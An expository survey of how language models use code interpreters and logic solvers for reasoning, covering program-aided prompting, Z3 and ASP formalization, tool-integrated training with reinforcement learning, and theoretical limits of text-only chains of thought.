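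A model that writes good code can still misread the question. Chen and colleagues examined 198 wrong answers that Program of Thoughts gave to numerical questions about financial reports. In 47% of them, the program used a wrong value, such as a number from the wrong place in a table. In 33% the steps were wrong, and in 15% both were wrong. The remaining 5% were probably correct answers that the scoring had rejected.

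### Where the gain lasted as models improved

Chen and colleagues repeated some of their tests with GPT-4, which came out in 2023:

| Test | Codex, text | Codex, program | GPT-4, text | GPT-4, program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 63.1 | 71.6 | 92.0 | 97.2 |
| SVAMP | 76.4 | 85.2 | 97.0 | 97.4 |
| AQuA | 45.3 | 54.1 | 72.4 | 84.4 |
| FinQA | 40.4 | 64.5 | 58.2 | 74.0 |

On SVAMP, GPT-4 made so few mistakes in text that a program could hardly help. On FinQA, which asks about companies' financial reports and often involves numbers in the millions, programs still raised accuracy by 15.8 points, even though Chen and colleagues accepted text answers that were off by up to 0.1%. On AQuA, the gain grew from 8.8 points with Codex to 12.0 with GPT-4. Most of Codex's gain came from problems that involved equations, symbolic manipulation, counting combinations or repeating a step many times. Its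 code and text answers were about equally accurate on plain arithmetic, geometry and probability.

By 2024 the gain from programs on GSM8K had disappeared. In tests by Sprague and colleagues, Llama 3.1 70B scored 96.1% with an ordinary chain of thought and 94.4% with a program run in Python, while GPT-4o mini scored 94.2% and 90.5%. On GSM-Hard, programs still raised Llama 3.1 70B's score from 47.8% to 68.0% and GPT-4o mini's from 52.2% to 70.4%. These gains were roughly half the gain of about 38 points for Codex.

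Reasoning models have since narrowed the gap further on some tasks. *Code-enabled language models can outperform reasoning models on diverse tasks* (Zhang, Colas and colleagues, 2025) compared ordinary models that could run code with reasoning models that worked only in text. The ordinary models could call the interpreter repeatedly, which should make code more useful than a single run would. On AIME problems, DeepSeek V3 scored 34.1% in text and 40.0% with code and a few examples, while DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model built on V3, scored 70.6% in text. But on Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 98.9% with code, compared with 87.4% for the reasoning model Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. A short loop can try every combination in Countdown, whereas the hard part of a competition problem is often finding the idea.

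### From sums to logic

A program for the bakery problem lists the steps that lead to the answer. For a logic puzzle, where the hard part is searching through possibilities, the model can instead list the conditions the answer must meet and leave the search to a program called a solver.

Different solvers handle different kinds of problem. A SAT solver takes statements about true-or-false variables and looks for values that make every statement true. An SMT solver also accepts numbers and other types of data. A planner takes a starting situation, a goal and a set of actions, each with its conditions and effects, and looks for a series of actions that leads to the goal.

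Consider a small puzzle. Ann, Ben and Cara live in three houses in a row, numbered 1 to 3 from left to right. Ann lives somewhere to the left of Cara. Ben does not live in the middle house. Ben and Ann are neighbours. Who lives where? To formalize the puzzle for an SMT solver, the model can give each person a variable that holds a house number:

| Statement | Constraint |
|---|---|
| There are three houses | Each variable is 1, 2 or 3 |
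| (not stated) Nobody shares a house | ann, ben and cara all differ |
| Ann lives to the left of Cara | ann < cara |
| Ben does not live in the middle | ben ≠ 2 |
| Ben and Ann are neighbours | ann = ben + 1 or ann = ben − 1 |

In Z3, an SMT solver from Microsoft that has a Python interface, this becomes:

```python
from z3 import *
ann, ben, cara = Ints("ann ben cara")
puzzle = Solver()
for house in (ann, ben, cara):
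    puzzle.add(house >= 1, house <= 3)
puzzle.add(Distinct(ann, ben, cara))
puzzle.add(ann < cara)
puzzle.add(ben != 2)
puzzle.add(Or(ann == ben + 1, ann == ben - 1))
puzzle.check()
print(puzzle.model())
```

The output puts Ben in house 1, Ann in house 2 and Cara in house 3. A person can check this by hand. Three people can occupy three houses in six ways, and in three of these Ann is to the left of Cara. Ruling out Ben in the middle house leaves two, and only one of those makes Ben and Ann neighbours.

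The constraint in the second row of the table is the easiest to forget because it does not appear in the puzzle's text. Readers supply such assumptions without noticing, but a solver uses only the constraints in the program. Without this one, Z3 could also put Ann and Cara together in house 2 if the condition on them were "not to the right of" instead of "to the left of".

A solver can also test whether a conclusion follows. To find out whether Ann must live in house 2, the program adds the constraint `ann != 2` and runs the solver again. No solution remains, so she must. If solutions exist both with a statement and with its opposite, the puzzle doesn't determine whether the statement is true.

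A solver is hardly needed for three houses. With twelve, the residents alone can be arranged in 479,001,600 ways, not counting their pets or professions. A model that works in text has to explore these possibilities in its chain of thought, but the program for twelve houses is only a few lines longer.

SatLM, a method from 2023, has a language model write constraints of this kind for Z3. Logic-LM and Faithful CoT, from the same year, also have a model translate the problem and a solver work out the answer. LINC, another system of that period, tries to reduce mistranslations by generating several translations of the same problem and taking a majority vote, as *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) describes.

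### Text reasoning against a solver

Sprague and colleagues used SatLM's method to compare chain of thought with the Z3 solver on two sets of logic questions. ContextHub states logical rules in simple sentences, while FOLIO uses more varied English. When Z3 could not run a model's program, they used a random guess as the answer.

| Test and model | Chain of thought | Program with Z3 | Programs that failed to run |
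|---|---|---|---|
| ContextHub, deduction: Llama 3.1 70B | 67.5 | 91.7 | 9.8 |
| ContextHub, deduction: GPT-4o mini | 59.2 | 90.7 | 7.8 |
| FOLIO: Llama 3.1 70B | 72.4 | 70.0 | 16.7 |
| FOLIO: GPT-4o mini | 70.4 | 62.6 | 25.1 |

The solver was far ahead on ContextHub's simple deductions. It lost on FOLIO, perhaps because a quarter of GPT-4o mini's programs did not run, as the last column shows. FOLIO has three possible answers, so if those questions were answered by guessing, about a third would be right, and the programs that did run must have been correct about 72% of the time. That is slightly better than chain of thought achieved on the whole test, though the questions with working programs may have been easier. Even so, much of the solver's deficit came from programs it could not read rather than from weak reasoning.

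ContextHub also has questions that ask for the cause of an outcome instead of its consequences. On these, Llama 3.1 70B gained 11.7 points from the solver and GPT-4o mini lost 2.2.

Sprague and colleagues also collected 1,218 comparisons between chain of thought and direct answers from 110 papers. On average, chain of thought added 14.2 points on symbolic tasks, 12.3 on mathematics, 6.9 on logic and less than one on all other tasks. Chain of thought therefore helped mostly on problems a program could also solve, and the researchers called it a "poor (but universal) approximation" to a solver. Their evidence predates reasoning models, whose longer chains of thought are a much better approximation.

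Being "universal" is still an important advantage, because a question about common sense may have no agreed translation into logic, and many practical tasks mix calculation with judgement. Chain of Code, which *Neuro-Symbolic Artificial Intelligence* (2025) counts among the program-aided methods, offers a compromise by letting the model write lines that no interpreter can run, such as a call to a made-up function that decides whether a review is sarcastic. The interpreter runs what it can, and the language model supplies the results of the other lines. *Agentic Tool Use in Large Language Models* (2026) lists further extensions, including ViperGPT, in which the model's program calls image-recognition software to answer questions about pictures.

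### Choosing the right formal language

Newer models write better programs, but they still depend on a suitable formal language. Ishay and Lee (2026), in *LLMs as ASP Programmers*, tested five models from 2025 on puzzles, planning and reasoning with exceptions. They used answer set programming (ASP), a language with a built-in way to express "unless". For example, a programmer can write a rule that a bird flies unless there is evidence that it is a penguin. Given only that Tweety is a bird, an ASP solver concludes that Tweety flies, but it withdraws that conclusion if someone adds the fact that Tweety is a penguin.

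SMT has no direct way to express such a rule, because adding facts to an SMT problem never removes a conclusion. Unless the program states that Tweety is not a penguin, the solver cannot settle the question. This limitation lowered accuracy on MultiLogicNMR, a test of reasoning with exceptions. Programs for an SMT solver scored about 35%, barely above the 33% expected from guessing, while the models scored between 53% and 59% when reasoning in text. With ASP, the models scored 92.9% on one half of the test and 84.3% on the other.

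For ordinary puzzles, however, SMT did better than ASP when the models had no reference material for either language. Ishay and Lee suspect that the models had seen more SMT code in training. A short guide to ASP in the prompt made up for this, raising the average score on the puzzles and planning tasks from 61.4% to 73.1%. A guide eight times as long raised it to only 70.0%.

Some contradictions are hard to find both by reasoning in text and with a standard solver. For example, three people might each claim to have shaken hands with an odd number of the others. Any one claim could be true, but all three cannot be, because each handshake is counted by two people and the counts must therefore add up to an even number. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) reports that language models struggle with larger problems of this type, where the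 contradiction appears only after many small statements are combined. Resolution, the proof method behind many SAT solvers, is also inefficient on them. Passing the statements to such a solver one by one may therefore not help much, whereas a program that adds up the counts would find the contradiction immediately.

A missing solver is less of an obstacle than it used to be. *LLM2SMT* (Janota and Olšák, 2026) describes how a coding agent built an SMT solver for one restricted class of problems without any human-written code. The solver performed competitively on standard tests.

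### What one attempt can achieve

Ishay and Lee also measured how far the models got with a single ASP program that they could not revise, which is the closest recent equivalent to the methods of 2022. These are averages over the five models:

| Task | Text only (%) | One program, one run (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Large logic-grid puzzles | 65.3 | 49.8 |
| A harder set, with grids up to 12 × 12 | 24.2 | 38.0 |
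| Unusual Sudoku variants | 8.4 | 31.6 |
| Planning with disguised rules | 64.2 | 44.0 |
| Exceptions: what must be true | 59.0 | 80.7 |
| Exceptions: what may be true | 52.9 | 80.3 |
| Conflicting rules with stated priorities | 84.7 | 57.6 |

The overall averages are close, at 51.3% in text and 54.6% with a program, but results varied widely between tasks. A single program helped most where the models did badly in text and hurt where they did fairly well. In the task with stated priorities, for instance, the question specifies which rule takes priority, so a model can follow the instructions in text. Using a solver adds little there, and the model may translate the problem incorrectly.

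The models differed just as much. Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 62.9% in text to 83.7% with a single program, while o4-mini fell from 63.4% to 36.6%. Their text scores were nearly equal, so a test without tools would not have shown which model could use a solver. As with the models of 2022, whether writing a program helped depended on the model's skill in the formal language.

Most of the failed programs did not run. On the grid puzzles and Sudoku variants, the four reasoning models in the test produced 610 failed programs, and 360 of them contained syntax errors. When the models could read the solver's output and revise their programs, only 18 syntax errors remained, and the average score of all five models across the tasks rose from 54.6% to 78.0%.

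## Alternating between reasoning and running code

In tool-integrated reasoning, a model can revise its programs while solving a problem, as the models in Ishay and Lee's tests did. The harness makes this possible, but most research since 2023 has focused on training models to do it well.

### The loop

Gou, Shao and colleagues (2023), in *ToRA*, wrote the procedure down as a short algorithm. In the style of Python, it looks like this:

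```python
text = problem
for call in range(max_calls):
    new_text = model.write(text)   # stops after a code block or an answer
    text = text + new_text
    if contains_answer(new_text):
        break
    output = sandbox.run(code_in(new_text))
    text = text + output
```

The model writes the reasoning and the code, and the harness does everything else. In *ReTool* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2025), for example, the model puts one tag before its code and another after it. When the closing tag appears, the harness sends the code to a sandbox, an isolated environment where a faulty program can do little damage.

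Apart from error messages, the model receives only what the program prints. A program that calculates the right number but never prints it returns nothing, so *R1-Code-Interpreter* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) instructs its model to use `print`. The harness must also reliably recognise the end of a code block. *Towards Effective Code-Integrated Reasoning* (Bai, Min and colleagues, 2025) explains that some harnesses run code only after the model writes a word that announces the output, so they can miss the call if the model writes something else after its code. The harness in that paper runs the code as soon as it finds a complete block.

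Every harness limits the number of runs. Gou and colleagues allowed three per problem and Bai, Min and colleagues up to four. Chen, Liu and colleagues allowed eight, with 60 seconds for each program. *Teaching Language Models to Reason with Tools* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2025) allowed 15. In Gou and colleagues' algorithm, an attempt ends at the limit even if the model has not answered. Li and colleagues' harness instead adds a message that no more code will run, and the model has to finish in text. These settings can affect a test score, because a model that needs five runs to solve a problem may fail it in a harness that allows only three.

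Harnesses also differ in whether they keep variables between runs. In one of Li and colleagues' worked solutions, about a point Q inside a triangle, the third program stores a formula for Q's horizontal coordinate as `Qx`, and the fourth substitutes a number into that formula to find a distance. This works because their Python session stays open between runs. In a harness that starts a new session for each run, the fourth program would stop with an error because `Qx` would be undefined.

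### Three runs on one problem

Chen, Liu and colleagues print a solution by R1-CI-14B, their trained version of a Qwen2.5 model with 14 billion parameters. The problem has nine lettered blocks in three stacks, and the model may move only the top block of a stack:

| Stack | Start, from bottom to top | Goal, from bottom to top |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | D | A F H |
| 2 | G C A F | C G I |
| 3 | B I E H | B D E |

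The model first wrote a program that used depth-first search, which follows one series of moves as far as it can before trying another. After 60 seconds the sandbox stopped the program and returned a timeout message. The model then wrote that this search was inefficient and replaced it with A* search, which explores the most promising positions first. The new program printed a list of moves, starting with H from stack 3 to stack 1. The model wrote a third program to check the moves by replaying them. That program printed "Correct", and the model gave the list as its answer.

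With a single run, the model would have had no answer. Its final answer passed the check, but the fourth move breaks the rules because block I is on top of F after the third move. Either the paper misprints the list of moves or the model's checking program did not test whether a block was free to move.

Bai, Min and colleagues looked at errors more systematically. Their trained model, which has 7 billion parameters, made 16 attempts at each of 60 AIME problems. Their percentages correspond to these counts:

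| | All programs ran | At least one program failed |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 209 | 136 |
| Wrong answers | 221 | 394 |
| Share correct | 49% | 26% |

They point out that 39% of the correct answers came from attempts with a failed program, and suggest that error messages help by making the model revise its work. The counts support this only modestly. Attempts with a failed program were about half as likely to succeed as those without one, although hard problems probably cause both failed programs and wrong answers. The last program ran without error in only 17 of the 136 successful attempts that included a failure. In the other 119, the model must have found the answer in an earlier result or by reasoning in text. Feng and colleagues' 32-billion-parameter model seems to have recovered from errors better, since the code in its correct answers nearly always ran by the end.

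### Learning from worked solutions

OpenAI has not published how it trained o3 and o4-mini to use an interpreter, so the public evidence on training comes mostly from smaller open models. The earliest approach was imitation. Gou and colleagues had GPT-4 use a mixture of text and code to solve problems from GSM8K and from MATH, a collection of competition problems. They kept 16,000 solutions with correct answers and no tool errors, and trained Meta's Llama 2 and Code Llama models to reproduce them.

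Most problems had only one such solution, so the models saw little variety. To add variety, Gou and colleagues sampled 64 new attempts per problem from the trained models and kept the correct ones. They also cut off wrong attempts partway through and had a 34-billion-parameter model finish them, because the early steps were often correct. The final training set had 69,000 solutions.

The 7-billion-parameter Code Llama model then scored 44.6% on MATH, slightly above the 42.5% GPT-4 scored in text but below the 51.8% it scored with programs. Without the additional solutions, the Code Llama model scored 40.2%, and without the written reasoning around the programs, it scored 36.8%. Removing the written reasoning lowered precalculus scores the most, from 31.0% to 14.7%, while number theory scores fell only from 50.7% to 45.9%.

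An interpreter helped much less without this training, and Code Llama of the same size scored only 16.6% with PAL prompts. The effect of the training without the interpreter is harder to judge. Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters scored 7.2% after training on the text solutions that come with the two datasets, and 40.1% after Gou and colleagues' training. But the second version also learned from GPT-4's solutions, so the whole difference can't be attributed to the interpreter.

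Later projects often use imitation as a "cold start", a short first stage before reinforcement learning. Feng and colleagues made their examples from solutions written in text. They replaced the manual calculations with code and its output, then discarded any solution that no longer reached the right answer.

Li and colleagues worked with DeepSeek R1, which already reasoned well in text. Adding one sentence at the start of its reasoning, suggesting several Python calls, raised the share of attempts that used code from 50% to 90%. The model still tended to do long calculations in text before turning to code, or to recalculate Python's results in text. Li and colleagues went through 30 problems by hand and inserted a hint wherever one of these habits appeared, such as a reminder that Python's arithmetic needs no checking. START, another system from 2025, instead inserts hints about code at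 random points in the reasoning.

### Rewarding the final answer

Reinforcement learning lets a model try habits beyond those in the examples it was trained to imitate. Feng and colleagues gave each attempt a reward of 1 if the final answer was right and −1 if it was wrong, with no separate reward for writing code, even if it ran. By the end of training, the model used code on about 98% of problems, and its programs were almost five times as long as before. Its responses shrank from about 10,000 tokens to 6,000, probably because programs replaced longer calculations.

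Some projects adjust the reward slightly. Chen, Liu and colleagues add 0.1 when the model keeps to the required format and subtract 0.1 when it doesn't, and they subtract another 0.1 if it takes more than six turns. Li and colleagues subtract 0.1 when every program in an attempt fails. A penalty of 0.5 made training erratic. With the 0.1 penalty, their 1.5-billion-parameter model reached 43.1% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 37.9% without it. Each figure is the best score from its training run, and the exam has only 30 problems, so luck could explain much of the difference.

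Several of these projects use an algorithm called GRPO, which has the model attempt each problem several times and compares every attempt with the group's average. Suppose the model solves a problem with probability p, and a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. Chen, Liu and colleagues show that, in a group of G attempts, the average squared distance of a reward from the group's mean is

p(1 − p)(1 − 1/G).

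The learning signal from a problem is strongest when the model solves it in half of its attempts. It falls to zero when the model always fails or always succeeds, because then no attempt is better than the others. This became a serious obstacle when one model was trained on 107 kinds of task, many of which it could hardly ever solve. Reinforcement learning improved the average score by only 3.3 points, compared with 27.4 when training covered a single task. Starting with the problems that gave the strongest signal raised the average gain across three model sizes from 3.4 to 9.3 points.

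The formula is incomplete, though. Li and colleagues compared training on problems that the model solved one time in eight with training on problems that it solved seven times in eight. The value of p(1 − p) is the same for both, but training on the harder problems improved the model more slowly and produced a better model in the end.

### Leaving the interpreter's output out of training

The text of an attempt contains tokens that the model wrote and tokens that the interpreter returned. Training should change the probabilities of the model's own tokens only. Payoungkhamdee, Laosaengpha and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Extrinsic and Intrinsic Properties for Effective Reasoning with Code Interpreter*, write the loss for the imitation stage, the quantity that training reduces, as

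L = −(1 / Σδⱼ) · Σ δⱼ log P(xⱼ | x₁, …, xⱼ₋₁),

where δⱼ is 1 if the model wrote token xⱼ and 0 if the interpreter returned it. In the bakery problem, the interpreter's "74" has a δ of 0, so it adds nothing to the loss. The model's closing sentence, that the bakery has 74 loaves, has a δ of 1. The interpreter's 74 still affects that sentence because it is part of the text the model continues.

Without this mask, training would also push the model to predict the interpreter's output, which means doing the calculation the interpreter is there to do. Reinforcement learning uses the same kind of mask, and Li and colleagues report that the mask made training much less likely to collapse.

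### Why training with several runs is unstable

Even with the mask, training can break down. *SimpleTIR* (2025) found that a model limited to one program per attempt learned smoothly, while one that could run several had sudden spikes in the size of its updates and then lost its abilities. The interpreter's output often contains tokens that the model gives an extremely low probability. Because this output becomes part of the next turn's input, the model's own writing also drifts towards improbable tokens. In one example, the drift began in the second turn, and the model was producing nonsense by the fourth.

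The rule for updating the model helps explain why improbable tokens do so much damage. PPO, the algorithm that Feng and colleagues used, compares a token's current probability with its probability when the model wrote it. If ρ is the ratio of the two, the token contributes

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A),

where A is positive for attempts that went better than expected and negative for those that went worse, and "clip" keeps ρ within ε of 1. A rise in probability from 0.50 to 0.51 gives a ρ of 1.02, but the same rise from 0.0001 gives a ρ of 101. If ε is 0.2 and A is 1, the clip caps the contribution at 1.2. If A is −1, the smaller of −101 and −1.2 is −101. The cap therefore has no effect, and one rare token in a bad attempt can dominate the update.

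A single reward for the whole attempt adds to the problem, because a sound first step gets the same penalty as the nonsense that follows it. *SimpleTIR* addresses this by filtering attempts before the model learns from them. Bai, Min and colleagues removed a standard bonus for randomness because it had amplified the noise from the interpreter. They also raised the number of permitted code runs from two to four during training, so that the model would not settle too early on one routine.

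### Separating the interpreter from the training

A model trained with an interpreter may beat its starting point because it can run code or simply because it has had more training. The clearest way to find out is to train two copies of one model, only one of which has an interpreter. Feng and colleagues did this with Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, and gave each copy its own round of imitation first:

| Version | AIME 2024 (%) | AIME 2025 (%) |
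|---|---|---|
| Before training | 26.7 | not reported |
| Imitation only, with interpreter | 40.9 | 34.5 |
| Reinforcement learning in text | 40.0 | 36.7 |
| Reinforcement learning with interpreter | 67.0 | 49.3 |

The copy with the interpreter scored 27.0 points higher than the text-only copy on one exam and 12.6 points higher on the other, even though it trained for 400 steps and the text-only copy trained for 1,080. Each exam has only 30 problems, so neither difference is precise, but both are large.

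With a stronger starting model, the interpreter no longer showed an advantage. Feng and colleagues also trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a Qwen model that had already learned to reason at length from R1's solutions. It scored 72.5% and 54.3% with an interpreter. Li and colleagues list the same model at 72.9% and 59.0% using text alone, without further training. Their tests allowed answers of up to 32,768 tokens, twice the maximum in Feng and colleagues' training, which may have favoured the text version.

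Li and colleagues fine-tuned this model on their 30 annotated solutions and about 800 more that the model had generated. Its average score on five mathematics tests rose from 77.5% to 81.3%, but the gain fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.055). It also used 36% fewer tokens, a statistically significant reduction (p < 0.001).

Training for the 1.5-billion-parameter version used 10,000 solutions from the larger models, then reinforcement learning on 1,000 hard problems. The average score rose from 48.1% to 56.4% or 58.3%, depending on the style of the examples. DeepScaleR, another team's model of the same size, scored 56.3% after reinforcement learning in text alone, so most of the improvement in accuracy may have come from training and not from the interpreter. The saving in tokens was larger, at 59% for the version that scored 56.4%.

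Bai, Min and colleagues started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which had not been through this kind of long reasoning training, and used 38,000 problems. Their results and those of the models they compared it with form a rough two-by-two table of averages over five tests:

| Model | In text (%) | With interpreter (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen's own instruction-tuned version | 27.3 | 40.2 |
| After reinforcement learning | 39.3 | 52.7 |

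The interpreter adds about 13 points in either row, and reinforcement learning adds about 12 in either column. The comparison is imperfect because another team trained the text-only model, Oat-Zero, differently. (The paper gives the last average as 52.4%, but the five scores average 52.7%.) ToRL, an earlier project that also used reinforcement learning with an interpreter, reached 50.5%, so the result does not depend much on one team's training method.

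Bai, Min and colleagues took the interpreter away from a trained model, and its performance dropped sharply. This test exaggerates what the interpreter adds, because the model had learned to rely on code where a text-trained model would have written out the steps. A separately trained text model is a fairer comparison.

They also measured pass@k. With many attempts per problem, the untrained model with an interpreter solved more problems than any other version, including the trained one. This suggests that the interpreter let the model solve new problems, while reinforcement learning mainly made correct answers more frequent. However, the versions of Li and colleagues' 32-billion-parameter model with and without code all reached the same maximum on the 2024 AIME, 28 of 30 problems. A strong reasoning model could apparently solve those problems in text with enough attempts, though with only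 two problems unsolved, there was little room for a difference to appear.

The savings in tokens can come with lower accuracy. On the three hardest tests, Bai, Min and colleagues' model used 1,726 tokens per answer and got 34.4% right. A DeepSeek reasoning model of the same size, working in text, used 13,831 tokens and got 44.7% right. Token counts also leave out the computing time needed to run the programs. In Chen, Liu and colleagues' training, running code took so long that they moved it to five separate machines with 64 processor cores each.

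Payoungkhamdee and colleagues kept the interpreter and changed the examples. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 rewrite Feng and colleagues' worked solutions so that they included more planning, checking and reasoning backwards from the goal, and kept the 1,915 rewritten solutions that had correct answers. They then trained three models by Feng and colleagues' method, with the original or the rewritten examples, followed by reinforcement learning. These are averages over two AIME exams and 500 problems from MATH:

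| Starting model | Before training (%) | Original examples (%) | Rewritten examples (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct | 22.7 | 51.6 | 52.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 28.2 | 44.7 | 49.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 51.8 | 74.0 | 65.6 |

They did not train a text-only version, so the large gains over the starting models combine the effects of the interpreter and the training. The last two columns differ only in the examples, and this changed the score by between +4.8 and −8.4 points. The rewritten examples saved tokens by making wrong answers shorter, but they hurt Qwen3-8B, the only reasoning model of the three. Testing a single tool-trained model may therefore measure the effect of its examples as much as the value of an interpreter.

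### Where the loop helps least

The benefit also depends on the subject. Bai, Min and colleagues found substantial gains from code in algebra, number theory and combinatorics, but hardly any in geometry, even after reinforcement learning. They argue that geometry depends more on setting up the problem correctly than on calculating precisely.

The paper's example of a failure doesn't illustrate this well. The problem is to find the distance from a point inside a tetrahedron to its four faces, which is the same for all of them. The paper attributes the failure to the model's assumption that three of the faces have equal areas, but that assumption is correct because every face has sides of √41, √80 and √89. The program still output the wrong distance, about 2.06 instead of 20√21/63, or about 1.45. The model then had to convert the decimal to an exact expression and, without running any more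 code, wrote 8√5/7, which is about 2.56. Another call to the interpreter would have exposed this last arithmetic mistake.

Outside mathematics, Li and colleagues tested their 32-billion-parameter model on chemistry questions from GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. It scored 47.5%, up from 40.6% before their training, and used 29% fewer tokens. In 81% of cases it used a Python library for working with molecules called RDKit, which appeared nowhere in their examples or prompts. Qwen's original training data probably included code that used RDKit, although Li and colleagues describe the model's use of it as discovering a new tool.

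## Working out what an interpreter can add

Scores from trained models show how much an interpreter helped on particular tests, but not whether the models could have done as well in text with longer answers or more attempts. Lin and Xu (2025), in *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning*, tried to settle this with two proofs and an experiment. The proofs are meant to show that an interpreter lets a model reach solutions that it could find in text only by an extremely lucky guess, or only at impractical length. Each proof contains a sound idea, but its stated conclusion is stronger than the argument supports.

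### Guessing an output

Lin and Xu describe a model by the solutions it can produce. Let q(y|x) be the probability that a text-only model responds to problem x with solution y, where y includes all of the reasoning. The model's support is the set of solutions with a probability above zero. This set is too broad to be useful because a language model gives almost every token at least a tiny probability. Empirical support therefore includes only solutions whose probability exceeds a threshold ε, roughly those the model would produce in a realistic number of attempts.

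The proof uses a random oracle, an imaginary function that gives each input a fixed string of m random bits. No reasoning can predict the string, so a model can learn it only by querying the function. A model with the oracle as a tool makes one call and copies the result. A text-only model must guess, and it succeeds with probability 2⁻ᵐ, which is about one in a million for 20 bits and about 3 in 10³⁹ for 128 bits. A long enough string brings this probability below any threshold above zero.

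From this, Lin and Xu conclude that the text-only model's empirical support is a strict subset of the tool-using model's. This requires the tool-using model to gain at least one solution and lose none. The oracle provides the gain. The proof rules out losses only for plain support, because a model can decline to use its tool. With a threshold, the size of each probability matters. Suppose ε is 1% and the text-only model writes a certain solution in 2% of its attempts. If the same model with an interpreter uses code in nine out of ten attempts, that solution may appear in only 0.2% of attempts and drop out of the empirical support.

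Training can cause this kind of shift. *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* (2026) reports that a model's text-only accuracy on BeyondAIME, a mathematics test, fell from 54.3% to 34.1% after training on solutions that all used tools. Without an interpreter, the model still wrote programs, made up their outputs and continued from them. It reached the length limit on 44% of its answers. Adding text-only solutions to the training data raised accuracy back to 49.0%. These results show how far tool training can move a model away from text solutions, but not that the model solved fewer problems with an interpreter, because this test didn't provide one.

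An evaluator can avoid the loss by splitting 2k attempts evenly between the original text-only model and the model with the interpreter. The combined attempts will solve every problem that the k text-only attempts solve.

The oracle argument also has little bearing on problems that text can solve. The sum of 93 and 39 isn't random, and a model can work it out. The argument fits a search engine better, since a text-only model that has never seen a page would have to guess its contents. In an appendix, Lin and Xu extend the argument to search. For ordinary calculation, the more useful question is how many tokens the work takes in text.

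### Paying by the token

Lin and Xu's other proof concerns length. They measure a solution's length by counting all the tokens in the prompt, the model's writing, and the tool's input and output. They treat solutions that carry out the same core algorithm as one strategy. A strategy is in a model's feasible support under a budget of B tokens if the model has some chance of writing at least one version of it that takes B tokens or fewer.

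A loop that repeats a step N times takes a few dozen tokens to write, apart from the extra digits in N itself, while imitating it in text takes on the order of N tokens. If each step takes ten tokens, a limit of 16,384 tokens, the one in Lin and Xu's experiment, runs out after about 1,600 steps. Their examples follow the same pattern:

| Task | Tokens for the program | Tokens in text |
|---|---|---|
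| Computing the N-th Fibonacci number | Roughly constant | Grows with N |
| Searching a network of V points and E links | Roughly constant | Grows with V + E |
| Solving n equations with n unknowns | Roughly constant | Grows with n², or n³ if every operation is written out |

Lin and Xu derive from this a theorem that, for large enough problems, the text-only model's feasible support is a strict subset of the tool-using model's. In the theorem as printed, a single problem size works for any budget. But in the proof they fix a budget first and then pick a problem too large for it, which shows only that every budget has such a problem. For a problem of fixed size, a large enough budget removes the advantage. A calculation of 10,000 steps at ten tokens each needs 100,000 tokens, which is far beyond their limit but would fit in a model that can write 200,000. An interpreter therefore gives any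 given product an advantage, but on fewer problems as output limits rise.

Input and output also count towards the token budget. Lin and Xu solve 1,000 equations with one line of Python, but the program also needs the million coefficients. Putting them in the prompt would use up most budgets before the model wrote anything, and printing the 1,000 unknowns might take another 10,000 tokens. The argument is strongest when a problem has a short statement and a short answer but needs a lot of computation, or when the program can read its data from a file.

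The theorem also counts strategies, not problems, and one of Lin and Xu's own examples shows the difference. A polygon has m sides of length a and n sides of a different length b, and it fits exactly inside a circle of radius a + b. For how many pairs of m and n, each up to 100, is this possible? The model set x = a/(a + b) and reduced the question to whether

m · arcsin(x/2) + n · arcsin((1 − x)/2) = π

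has a solution between 0 and 1. It then wrote a loop that tested all 10,000 pairs, and the interpreter printed 940, which is correct. No model could test 10,000 pairs one by one in 16,384 tokens of text. But a short argument about how the left side behaves between x = 0 and x = 1 shows that one of the two numbers must be at least 7 and the other at most 5, which gives 2 × 94 × 5 = 940 pairs. The loop is out of reach in text, while the problem is not.

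In another respect, the theorem understates what an interpreter offers. It counts a strategy as feasible if its probability is above zero, so doing fifty additions in text is "feasible" even if the chance of getting them all right is half a percent. Much of an interpreter's practical value comes from making such calculations reliable, which feasible support doesn't measure.

### What a long chain of thought can compute

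Complexity theorists have studied how much a transformer can compute in text alone. They often compare it with a circuit, a network of simple logic gates, because a transformer also passes its input through a fixed number of layers. The most important class of problems here is TC⁰, which contains those that fixed-depth circuits can solve with a number of gates that grows only polynomially with the input length n (as n² or n³, for example). The gates compute AND, OR, NOT and "majority", which outputs 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1.

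Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, survey what theorists have proved about yes-or-no questions:

| Length of the chain of thought | What a transformer can decide |
|---|---|
| None, or about log n tokens | At most the problems in TC⁰ |
| About n tokens | At most what an ideal computer can decide in about n² steps |
| Any polynomial in n | Exactly what a computer can decide in polynomial time |
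| Unlimited | Anything a computer can decide |

The exact conditions differ by row. Most of the results assume that numerical precision grows slowly with the input, and the two middle rows assume an idealised form of attention that averages over the highest-scoring positions.

The constructions behind the lower rows show why computing in text takes so many tokens. The transformer imitates a Turing machine, an idealised computer that moves along a tape and reads and writes symbols. At each step, the transformer writes down what the machine did. To find the symbol at the machine's current position, the transformer adds up all the past moves to work out that position, then looks up what the machine last wrote there. The chain of thought serves as the machine's memory and gets longer with every step.

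An interpreter therefore can't extend the range of problems that a transformer could solve with unlimited text, but it makes the computation shorter and more reliable. The value of a long chain of thought rests partly on the assumption that TC⁰ is smaller than the class of problems solvable in polynomial time, which most theorists believe but nobody has proved. If the assumption is true, some simple-looking tasks need written steps. *Let Me Think!* (2025) gives the example of deciding whether two points in a network are connected.

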